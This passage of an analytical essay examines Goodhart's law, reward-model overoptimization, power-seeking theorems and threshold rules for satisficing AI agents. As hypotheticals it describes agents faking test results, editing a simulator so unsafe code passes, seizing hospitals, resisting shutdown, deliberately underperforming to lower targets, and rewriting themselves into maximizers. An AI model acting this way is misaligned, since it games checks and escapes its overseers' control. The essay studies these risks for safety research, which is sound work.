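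Kwa and colleagues then tested real reward models, which companies train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use as proxies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with one small and one medium-sized model, and used the medium-sized one to score another 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, though they point out that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed and that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors.

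They also think errors probably depend on true value in practice, though both of their theorems assume independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When true value and error are both normally distributed and true value varies more, the correlation among the top options still goes to zero, but their true value keeps rising, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true value is smallest, and the true value of the top options falls to its minimum. The charity's proxy could easily have errors like that, since a plan that fakes every result cures nobody and so has the largest error.

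Kwa and colleagues call their bad case of a failed proxy catastrophic, but the agent in it does no worse on average than one that picks blindly. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the word for something much worse, an agent undoing benefits that people had already secured. They compare the agent's results with what people would have if nobody deployed it, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is usually far lower. For example, a charity agent that leaves patients as ill as they were is useless but not catastrophic in this sense, while one that ruins the hospitals could be.

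### Experiments on pushing a proxy too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring human preferences is expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. Then they had a language model write n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, which is roughly like setting q to 1/n.

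As n grew, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for n up to 1,000:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The curve then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave higher true scores.

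One of their results complicates the idea that capability itself is the danger. When they replaced the language model with one five times as large, its answers started out better and gained less from optimization. But the true score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was nearly the same. The more capable model didn't break the proxy with less selection. The danger comes if an agent uses its capability to select harder, for example by comparing a million plans instead of a thousand.

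A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same problem in training methods that have no separate reward model.

These experiments left open how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a model with 70 billion parameters to stand in for the truth, and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the amount of selection at which the true score was highest.

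This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is extremely slow growth. For the smallest proxies, the formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the peak, while a straight line accounted for 57 percent. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

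They also derive a rule for how hard to select. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far selection moves an agent from its starting behaviour, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Selecting harder than that risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. For a quantilizer this divergence is at most ln(1/q), so by their rule 1/q should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Under the 90 percent rule with exponential values, going from a thousand plans to a million makes q about 500 times smaller, so the charity would need about 500 times as much data on its proxy to justify the 90 percent rule. The derivation assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, so it is a guide to how requirements grow and doesn't establish that a particular q is safe.

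Both experiments use a larger reward model as the "truth," so neither can reveal a mistake that the proxy shares with that model, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

### Whether anyone can find the breaking point

Maier and colleagues think nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because a developer can't write the true goal as a formula and so can't know the tail of the proxy's error. They add that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out, and conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

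The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is too strong for a familiar task with frequent checks. Gao and colleagues predicted the shape of the decline well beyond the range they had measured, and Aouad and colleagues can say how the limit should move with the data. But both teams could look up the true score whenever they liked. A charity can do something similar by following up a sample of patients as its agent gets more selective, and stopping when real cures level off. This works if the agent's strategies change gradually and a bad result is visible and reversible. It doesn't work if the first sign of trouble is that the agent has taken over the laboratories, so the claim is much more plausible for a new strategy whose first failure could be irreversible.

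The evidence for a strong default is also mixed. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. But Gao and colleagues point out that if their proxies had only independent, normally distributed errors, the true score would never have fallen, but it did. Light tails in two reward models don't rule out errors that depend on true value.

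Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting the size of the model. But if the breaking point is unknown, nobody can tell whether a given margin is too small or wastefully large.

The theory in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, has the same gap. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in their model because serious damage takes competence. In their example, an agent that manages an energy grid's software has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator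 so that its code still passes the tests.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization do better than acting without any information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. This supports having a limit but doesn't determine where to set it. The catastrophe result is about an agent that takes the top-scoring policy, so it leaves open how much of the danger remains for one that picks at random from the top tenth.

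### True good and the score

The main reply to step 4 of the argument is that the moral standard requires near-maximal *true* good, not a near-maximal proxy score. An agent that fakes 99,960 negative tests has therefore failed the standard as badly as it could. Goodhart failure would then violate the standard rather than result from following it.

The power-law example shows how large the difference can be. Among a million plans whose true values lie evenly between 0 and 1, about 100,000 reach 90 percent of the best true value, but only one or two reach 90 percent of the best score. Plans that score 1.0, a third of the highest score, have an average true value of about 0.98. Any score above 1 must be too high, just as a count of 300,000 cures must be too high if only 100,000 people have the disease. An agent that understood the errors could therefore do almost as much good as it can while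 ignoring the highest-scoring plans.

To act on this difference, an agent must first treat the score as evidence about something else it is trying to achieve. It also needs some idea of where the score is likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors average zero, then

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V/(V + E)

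where V is the variance of true values and E is the variance of errors. Suppose that plans cure 50 patients on average. A familiar plan has a score of 80, and its error variance is a quarter of V, so the agent should expect 74 cures. A strange new plan has a score of 100, but its error variance is four times V, so the agent should expect only 60. It should choose the familiar plan, even though a maximizer of scores would choose the new one.

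This correction helps only when the agent knows that some scores are less reliable than others. If E equals V for every plan, the agent has to discount all the scores equally, and the plans' ranking doesn't change. To expect 90 real cures, it would need a plan that scores 130, so a demanding standard for true good puts more pressure on the proxy in this case than the same standard applied to the score.

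An agent can do better if it can check its plans. It could try a high-scoring plan on a hundred patients and examine them a month later, or ask the charity whether a new kind of plan counts as a cure. Marklund and colleagues similarly propose that agents keep learning what people prefer while working, instead of pursuing a proxy fixed beforehand. The agent must also be allowed to choose a lower-scoring plan, and it must not be able to influence the check. If the grid agent can edit the simulator, passing a test no longer shows that its plan is good.

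Even a careful agent's estimates have errors. If it compares a million plans by their corrected values and accepts only those within 10 percent of the best, very few may pass, and some may pass because the correction was wrong. So the acceptable share still matters for an agent that sincerely aims at true good, though only because of the errors that remain after correction and checking. If those errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, a near-maximal standard can be quite safe from Goodhart failure. Otherwise, the agent may do more good by settling for a plan it has reason to trust. An agent trained to pursue the count of negative tests for its own sake has no reason to make these corrections, because it doesn't treat the count as an estimate of anything else.

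## Checking whether power-seeking returns

A demanding threshold could lead to power-seeking even if the proxy never fails. For example, an agent with a perfect measure of cures could still take over a country's hospitals, because controlling them would let it cure more people. But there is some reason to think that satisficing never removed this danger, in which case the threshold would not be bringing it back.

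### Whether satisficing removed the problem

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all the options whose expected value reaches the threshold. They prove that this agent, like a maximizer, tends to make choices that keep more outcomes open. The tendency holds across a set of possible goals, which they generate by taking any assignment of values to outcomes and shuffling the values in every possible way. If the outcomes reachable through a powerful choice include n relabelled copies of those reachable through a limited choice, the goals that favour the powerful choice outnumber those that favour the limited one by at least n to 1.

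Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose any one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. The table shows how often the agent accepts shutdown, averaged over all 24.

| Outcomes that reach the threshold | How often shutdown is one of them | Chance of choosing shutdown when it is | Average chance of shutdown |
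|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first row describes a maximizer. Lowering the threshold makes shutdown acceptable more often, but it also makes more of the alternatives acceptable. These two effects cancel exactly, so the agent takes the powerful choice three quarters of the time at every threshold that at least one outcome can reach.

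The satisficer is worse in one respect. If designers managed to make shutdown the outcome the agent valued most, as it is under six of the assignments, a maximizer would be certain to accept it, but a satisficer with two acceptable outcomes would accept it at most half the time. Turner and Tadepalli's own example has the same feature. Pac-Man can run into a ghost, or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. With values of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, the satisficer is certain to escape under two of the six possible assignments and has an even chance of escaping under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to escape.

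The proof depends on what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability: if someone swaps the values of two outcomes, the agent swaps how it treats them. For every assignment of values that leads the agent to shutdown, several others therefore lead it elsewhere. The result covers every agent whose choices depend only on the expected values of its options, including one that tries to get the *lowest* value it can. It doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its values are.

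Greater capability strengthens the tendency to seek power even if the threshold stays the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) states the general result that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. If staying in operation offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the average chance of shutdown would fall from 1/4 to 1/100. But the agent has to be able to find those outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it pursue anything beyond that room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget and therefore more prone to seek power.

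### How far the result reaches

The assumption that matters most is that the agent chooses at random among the passing outcomes rather than among actions. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that tossed a coin between shutdown and staying in operation would accept shutdown half the time. If an agent took the first passing option it found, as Simon's chooser does, its choice would depend on the order of its search.

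A designer could also tell the agent to accept shutdown whenever shutdown meets the threshold. Under this rule, the average chance of shutdown (second column of the table) rises from 1/4 to 1 as more outcomes meet the threshold. A low threshold does reduce power-seeking in this case, because shutdown meets it more often.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* develops a design of this kind. Its agent tracks several quantities separately instead of adding them into one score. It might be told, for example, to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. Many plans usually satisfy such an instruction, and the agent uses safety criteria to choose among them, so Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't apply to it. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals satisfy the instruction whenever that is feasible, but the safety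 criteria are rules of thumb and aren't guaranteed to detect every grab for power.

Thorstad raises two objections to an earlier version of the theorem, which was about maximizers, and both also apply to satisficers. The first is about counting outcomes. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states and the alternatives still had three, the agent in the example above would enter Dreamland three quarters of the time. Either this would really happen, and designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but if it is right, the number of outcomes is also a poor guide to what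 an agent will do about shutdown.

His other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could swap the values he gives these outcomes, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffled assignments that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training similarly gives an agent particular values.

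Shuffling is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, which is how Tarsney uses it. But the charity isn't completely ignorant, because it trained its agent to cure people, so the theorem is weak evidence about what this agent will do. It is better evidence that a low threshold alone doesn't protect designers who have failed to control their agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world. They also say that a tendency to seek power is no cause for concern in an agent aligned with human interests.

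### Whether a satisficer stays one

Even a satisficer that behaves safely at first might not remain a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which dates from 2011, Armstrong imagines an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it can rewrite its own code, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer. Let U be the value it achieves and E the expected value. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected value, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

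E(U if the agent is a maximizer) ≥ E(U if the agent is a satisficer)

If making paperclips requires a complicated strategy and rewriting its own code is simple, a satisficer can reach its target more easily by turning itself into a maximizer, unless others penalize it for being one. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless designers write exceptionally good rules against such rewrites.

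This argument shows that a satisficer would be content to become a maximizer, but not that it would want to. One commenter objected that a satisficer already above its threshold would be equally content to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not.

Another commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which it doesn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine to get ten, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. To meet her target, she has to become a maximizer, or at least commit to a whole strategy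 in advance, which here means acting exactly as a maximizer would.

Sally's target equals the best she can expect. If it were 90 percent of the best, or 8.1, she could meet it and remain a satisficer. At 95 percent, or 8.55, she would have to become a maximizer. The commenters didn't vary the target, but doing so shows that an agent may be required to become a maximizer when its threshold is close to the best possible result, even though a modest threshold would only permit it.

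Some commenters thought the problem was Armstrong's definition. His agent would be satisfied with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, since that is ten paperclips on average. If the agent instead ignored any paperclips after the ninth when calculating the average, this gamble would be almost worthless. Armstrong replied that an agent that tries to get the highest possible capped average is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much it can value any outcome. Like Bostrom's ten-paperclip agent, it can always try to become slightly more certain of success.

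In an article on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a more careful version, in which the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of painting one car pink. This agent may stop, but a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance also meets the threshold, however extreme it is. Yudkowsky calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because the agent approves of its own way of thinking, but not reflectively stable, because it approves of other ways too. An agent that can't change its own code might still build a separate maximizer, or add a planning step that picks the top-ranked solution where a random good one would do.

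In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong says that satisficers aren't reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. Both his description and Yudkowsky's can be right, since Yudkowsky's fits an agent that can reach its threshold without changing, and Armstrong's fits Sally.

Armstrong's post also gives a counterexample to the idea that every agent of this sort becomes a maximizer. Its agent tries to keep the expected value between two limits, and maximizing might exceed the upper one. Suppose the agent must choose one of two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If its limits are just below and just above 1/2, it can choose at random, because the average is 1/2. But always taking the larger number gives an average of 2/3, so if the limits are close to 2/3, only policies close to that one work. The counterexample therefore fails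 when the permitted range is near the highest achievable expected value.

An upper limit on the *expected* value doesn't rule out extreme plans, even when the limit is below the best possible result. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong explains that the agent can mix an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency, and concedes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. If the charity tells its agent to keep the expected number of cures between 55 and 65, the agent could adopt a plan with a 0.0006 probability of taking over every hospital and curing 100,000 people, and otherwise do nothing. The expected number of cures would be 60. The agent may also have a reason to avoid information, since learning the truth could push its estimate out of the permitted range.

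Armstrong has also sketched a satisficer that would not effectively help a maximizer with the same goal, or effectively resist an agent with the opposite goal. This design addresses the problem more directly, because turning into a maximizer is a way of helping one.

All these arguments are about idealized agents. In an online discussion of how AI models might acquire open-ended goals, Young objects that the idea of an agent becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far", and that models trained to be helpful do stop. This is a fair objection to treating the change as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about future agents that can easily rewrite themselves, since current models may stop because of habits from training rather than because of a threshold.

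### From permitting power to requiring it

A rising threshold can require an agent to seize power where a fixed threshold would only permit it. The arguments about ordinary satisficers don't need this stronger result. Suppose the charity's agent can cure at most 100 people by lawful means, but could cure 10,000 by seizing control of the region's hospitals. A fixed threshold of 90 permits either course. If the threshold is instead 90 percent of everything the agent can reach, it is 9,000, which the agent can meet only by seizing control. None of the writers above works through this case. The result and the calculations that follow are derived from the definition of a share rule.

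Reducing the percentage hardly helps, because the best lawful plan passes only if the required share is at most 1 percent (100/10,000). A 2 percent share is far from maximization, but it sets the threshold at 200 and so requires the seizure. An absolute threshold of 200 would also require it, and a fixed gap would have to be at least 9,900 for the lawful plan to pass. The danger therefore depends on whether permitted means can reach the threshold, and they may not, even when it is far below the best outcome. This means step 5 of the argument can be true when step 3 is false.

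When the threshold permits a seizure of power but doesn't require it, designers have other ways to prevent it. If one of 50 passing plans is a seizure, an agent that picks among them at random has a 2 percent chance of choosing it, and a good safety criterion could reduce that to zero. If every passing plan is a seizure, neither method can help unless the agent is allowed to miss its threshold.

Thorstad's objection to shuffled values doesn't apply here, because the example specifies the agent's goal. But his point that agents can care about several things does. If the agent's measure of value includes the harm of taking control away from people, the seizure may be worth less than 100 overall, which would make the lawful outcome the best one. So the example works only if the measure omits or underrates this harm, or if 9,900 extra cures really outweigh it. In the second case, the rule requires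 the seizure even though the agent's measure is accurate.

An attempt to seize power can also fail, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. Suppose success produces 10,000 cures and failure produces none. The table shows the result of applying a 90 percent rule to the two plans' expected cures.

| Chance that the seizure succeeds | Expected cures from the seizure | Threshold | Does the lawful plan pass? | Does the seizure pass? |
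|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 90 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | No | Yes |

The rule forbids the seizure when the chance of success is below 0.9 percent and requires it when the chance is above about 1.1 percent. A small improvement in the agent's abilities can therefore make a forbidden seizure required. If a failed seizure did as much harm as losing 1,000 cures, the change would come at about a 10 percent chance of success, but it would be just as abrupt.

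Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about maximizers, which is that most are tempted by near-absolute power unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or they can already expect excellent results without it. A low threshold helps create the second exception, because an agent that cares only about reaching the threshold has little to gain from power if lawful work is almost certain to produce enough. That exception disappears as the threshold rises beyond what lawful work can produce.

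A rising threshold may also change the kind of power an agent wants. Tarsney describes a choice between removing one outcome, which leaves the rest equally likely, and making one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent wants the best chance of reaching its threshold. If three outcomes are good enough, it should remove the bad one, which guarantees success, because boosting a good one gives only a 5/6 chance. If the threshold rises until only one outcome is good enough, the agent should boost that outcome, which gives a 1/2 chance, because removing a bad one gives only 1/3. Tarsney uses these cases to show that people can't always say which option counts as more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

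Self-preservation follows the same pattern. Suppose an agent can cure 10,000 people a year for ten years and must cure 90 percent of that total, or 90,000 people. If people want to shut it down after eight years, it will have cured at most 80,000, so it must resist if it can. An agent with an absolute threshold of 60 cures could reach it in little more than two days. After that, it would not need to resist shutdown to meet its threshold, though nothing would forbid it to resist.

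Redwood Research's proposal to keep an AI system's unintended wants satisfied relies on those wants being easy to satisfy. If developers needlessly leave such a want unsatisfied, they turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. But a want for 90 percent of whatever the system could obtain would become harder to satisfy as its abilities grew, and developers would eventually be unable to satisfy it without giving up control.

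### How power and the threshold drive each other

Gaining power can raise the threshold again. Suppose that each year an agent can either treat patients with the resources it already has or first seize enough to treat ten times as many. There are 100,000 new patients a year, and the threshold is 90 percent of the best the agent could do that year, including by seizing resources.

| Year | Cures possible with existing resources | Best available outcome (M) | Threshold (T) |
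|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

In each of the first three years, the agent can't meet the threshold T without seizing more. Each seizure raises M for the following year, which raises T, so the agent has to seize more again. The loop ends in year 4 only because there are no more patients. An agent whose task was to prove theorems might never run out of theorems to prove, so its loop might never end.

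This loop is also a derivation, and it doesn't occur under every share rule. If each seizure multiplies what the agent can do by g and the required share is f, the seizure is necessary only when f × g is greater than 1. The agent must therefore seize resources that would increase its output by more than about 11 percent if the required share is 90 percent, or more than double it if the share is 50 percent. Smaller gains can add up if the rule applies over a longer period. With a 90 percent share, no single gain of 5 percent is necessary, but three in a row make almost 16 percent. A rule that compares the agent's output in the third year with the best it could have achieved by then therefore requires at least one of them.

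Depending on when the charity calculates M, the rule can create the opposite incentive, to stay weak and so owe less. An agent that can cure 10,000 people owes 9,000 cures under a 90 percent rule. If it deletes its best methods and can then cure only 100, it owes 90. An agent that cares about patients has no reason to do this, but one that cares only about meeting its threshold might, if a lower threshold is easier or less risky to meet. If the charity estimates M from test results, the agent might also do badly on purpose, which would lower its threshold without reducing its ability. This too is derived from the rule, though it resembles Armstrong's case of an agent that avoids information to keep its estimate within the permitted range.

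The charity could try to close this loophole by calculating M before the agent makes any choice about its own abilities. If the agent then deleted its methods, it would have 100 possible cures and a threshold of 9,000, so it would fail. But for the same reason, the agent would fail if it turned down extra resources that would have let it do much better, which drives the loop. If the charity instead calculates M each year from the resources the agent already has, the agent never needs to seize more, but it can lower next year's threshold by giving some up. Pretending to be weak remains a problem under either version.

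An absolute threshold creates neither incentive, because it doesn't depend on M. If the charity wants a share rule and has to accept one of the two problems, the incentive to stay weak seems safer. An agent that weakens itself leaves people ill whom it could have cured, but the charity can still replace it. The charity may not be able to replace an agent that has spent three years taking over hospitals.

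## Choosing a rule that stays short of the maximum

A threshold set as a share of the best outcome can require an agent to seize power, while one set at a fixed number lets a very capable agent stop when most patients are still ill. To avoid both problems, a designer can cap the threshold, make it rise more slowly than ability, or base it on something other than everything the agent could do.

The table compares four such rules with the 90 percent share. The cap sets the threshold at 0.9M or 500, whichever is smaller, and the slower rise sets it at 9√M. The authorized-means rule requires 90 percent of the best the agent could do by means people have permitted. The table takes that best to be 100 cures, however capable the agent becomes. The human-reference rule requires what a competent person would achieve with the same task, here 80 cures.

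| Rule | Threshold when M = 100 | When M = 10,000 | When M = 1,000,000 | Plans that pass out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent share | 90 | 9,000 | 900,000 | 1 |
| Cap | 90 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Slower rise | 90 | 900 | 9,000 | 110 |
| Authorized means | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 in every 100 authorized plans |
| Human reference | 80 | 80 | 80 | 12,500 |

The last column assumes heavy-tailed values, so that one plan in x is worth more than x. These comparisons follow from the definitions of the rules and don't come from a published study.

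### Caps and slower rises

With the cap, the threshold stops rising once M reaches about 556. After that, one plan in 500 meets the threshold however many the agent compares, so the quantilizer's bound on harm stops getting weaker. But the agent may still have to seize power. In the earlier case, where lawful means could cure only 100 people, the threshold would be 500 and the agent would still have to seize the hospitals. The cap prevents this only if it is no higher than what lawful means can achieve. A higher cap still shortens the cycle in which each seizure raises the next year's threshold. If a seizure multiplies the agent's capacity by ten, one seizure takes it from 100 cures to 1,000, and it can then meet a threshold of 500 every year without another.

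An agent that could cure a million people and stops at 500 is in much the same position as Achilles, so a cap needs a good reason. The reason might be that only 500 people have the disease, or that the charity can examine only 500 patients a year and doesn't trust results it hasn't checked. In the second case, the cap should rise only when the charity can check more patients, even if the agent becomes able to cure more.

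Under the slower rise, an agent that becomes a hundred times as capable owes ten times as much. This looks like a compromise, but it can still leave people without help, as Mulgan's emergency ward illustrates. If a doctor who can treat 200 patients owes 9√200, or about 127, she may leave the other 73 untreated even if she isn't tired. The rule also becomes more selective as the agent compares more plans. One plan in 900 passes when M is 10,000, but only one in 9,000 when M is a million. And it can require a seizure whenever 9√M exceeds what lawful means can achieve. If those means can cure 100 people, this happens once M exceeds about 123.

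The formula fails for weak agents, because it would require an agent that can cure at most 25 people to cure 45. Taking the smaller of 9√M and 0.9M fixes this, but it is hard to see why a square root should describe anyone's duties. A designer could instead choose a cube root or a logarithm, which would set a very different standard for the most capable agents.

### Rules that depend on people

The authorized-means rule is the only one of the four that can never require an unauthorized seizure, because it bases the threshold only on plans the agent is authorized to carry out. The threshold therefore rises with the agent's permissions instead of its abilities. If the charity gives its agent ten times the budget, and that budget allows 1,000 cures, the agent must provide 900.

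This could go wrong in two ways. First, if asking for a larger budget is itself an authorized act, the best authorized plan might be to ask for control of every hospital. The agent may then have to ask for it as persuasively as the rules allow. The charity can avoid this by fixing the permitted means at the start of each year and leaving requests for more out of the calculation. Second, the rule still requires a 90 percent share, only of a smaller set. If good authorized plans are rare, few plans pass, and one may pass because it fakes results using laboratory access that the charity granted for honest purposes.

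The rule also shifts the moral complaint from the agent to the charity. When the agent stops at 90 cures, it can reply that it was not allowed to do more, and the patients can then ask the charity why not. That seems right if the charity knows things about the agent's reliability that the agent can't be trusted to judge, but the rule would be a poor excuse for a charity that never reviewed the permissions it set.

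Setting the threshold at what a competent person would achieve at the same task is attractive because people already have some idea of what to expect from a competent doctor or manager. But "the same task" is ambiguous. If the person has only the same staff and budget as the agent, they might cure 80 patients, and the agent could meet that threshold while leaving nearly everyone ill. If the person can also use the agent's abilities, they can do whatever the agent can, so the threshold returns to the maximum. The rule gives no threshold for tasks that no person could do, such as comparing a million patient records overnight.

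The reference can instead govern how the agent works. A competent manager wouldn't take over a region's hospitals, so an agent that had to work as she does wouldn't either. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* includes a measure for this, in which the agent can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare its behaviour with a default policy learned from watching people. For a single action, the penalty is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking it and a person's. If the agent takes an action half the time, the penalty is zero when people also take it half the time, and about 13 when they take it once in a million times. The penalty discourages takeovers, but it discourages unfamiliar cures just as much.

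Armstrong considered combining these ideas in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015). He observed that people usually choose a threshold after looking at how hard the goal is to achieve, and he wanted to automate that choice while keeping the agent's effect on the world small. He suggested testing whether the agent would use imaginary destructive powers if it could do so freely. A commenter proposed that the agent consider plans in increasing order of effort and side effects, and stop at the first one that passes. To keep a room at the right brightness, for example, it would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun.

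This ordering is probably more useful than any adjustment to the formula for T, because it affects which passing plan the agent chooses. A low threshold helps here because the agent is likely to find a plan that meets it early in the list. But somebody has to measure side effects, and a plan that hides them would be placed too early. Another commenter worried that if killing everyone took hardly any extra effort, an agent might do so while making its ten paperclips because that plan came up first.

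### Agents that aim for a range

All of these rules set a minimum, but none requires the agent to stop there. Aspiration-based agents have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the simplest design from SatisfIA, a research project led by Heitzig, the agent must make the expected total *equal* a target.

An agent could meet such a target on average even if every possible outcome were terrible. In SatisfIA's example, an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that produced the right average. SatisfIA's algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead. It calculates the lowest and highest totals it could still expect after each action, chooses actions whose ranges lie around the target, and adjusts the target as events unfold.

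In one of the project's examples, an agent wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. Public transport gives it a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, so it can expect between two and four apples. Suppose its target is three, halfway along that range. If it arrives, it can get between three and six, so its new target is 4.5, again halfway. It meets this target on average by tossing a coin to decide between one pack and two. Its expected total at the outset is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, which matches its original target, though it will actually come home with none, three or six.

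SatisfIA proves that this procedure meets any target the agent could meet, whether a single value or a range, provided the agent's model of the world is correct. But individual actions can still be extreme when the average is right, and two simple criteria meant to moderate them failed. In the test, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could pick or eat up to six a day. The first criterion discouraged the agent from letting its remaining target get close to the limit of what was possible, and it picked six apples on each of the first two days. The second discouraged large daily changes, and the agent did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth, and then had to pick six on each of the last two. SatisfIA attributes both failures to the criteria covering only one step ahead.

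A target range is different from a set-point, which the agent tries to stay as close to as possible. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a standard set-point model, in which an agent minimizes the expected distance between its internal state and an ideal one, as an animal eats to reduce its hunger. Such an agent is still optimizing, even though it doesn't want ever more food. If the charity's agent had to minimize its expected distance from 60 cures, it could always try to make a result of exactly 60 slightly more certain, which is the problem with Bostrom's ten-paperclip agent. An agent with a target range of 55 to 65 can accept any plan whose expected total falls inside it.

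### Planning with several criteria

The 2024 algorithm extends this approach to several quantities at once. Suppose the charity wants between 55 and 65 cures and is willing to spend between €40,000 and €50,000. On a graph of cures against money, the acceptable results form a rectangle. Before acting, the agent finds three complete plans whose expected results form a triangle overlapping the rectangle. These plans may be extreme, and the agent uses them only as reference points. At each step, it then does the following:

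1. It chooses one action freely from everything available, and three more that lead toward the three corners of the triangle.
2. For each of the four actions, it shifts the rectangle, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits inside the results that are still achievable after that action.
3. It calculates probabilities for the four actions that keep the average result inside the original rectangle and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
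4. It picks one of the four with those probabilities, carries it out, and observes what happens.
5. It shifts and shrinks the chosen action's rectangle to fit the new situation, and starts again.

With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference plans. A designer can apply safety criteria in the first step, the free choice, because the other three actions can correct for its effect on the totals. One suggested criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given situation if it tried. The paper advises against strictly minimizing any such criterion. It recommends choosing at random, with safer actions more likely, because a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

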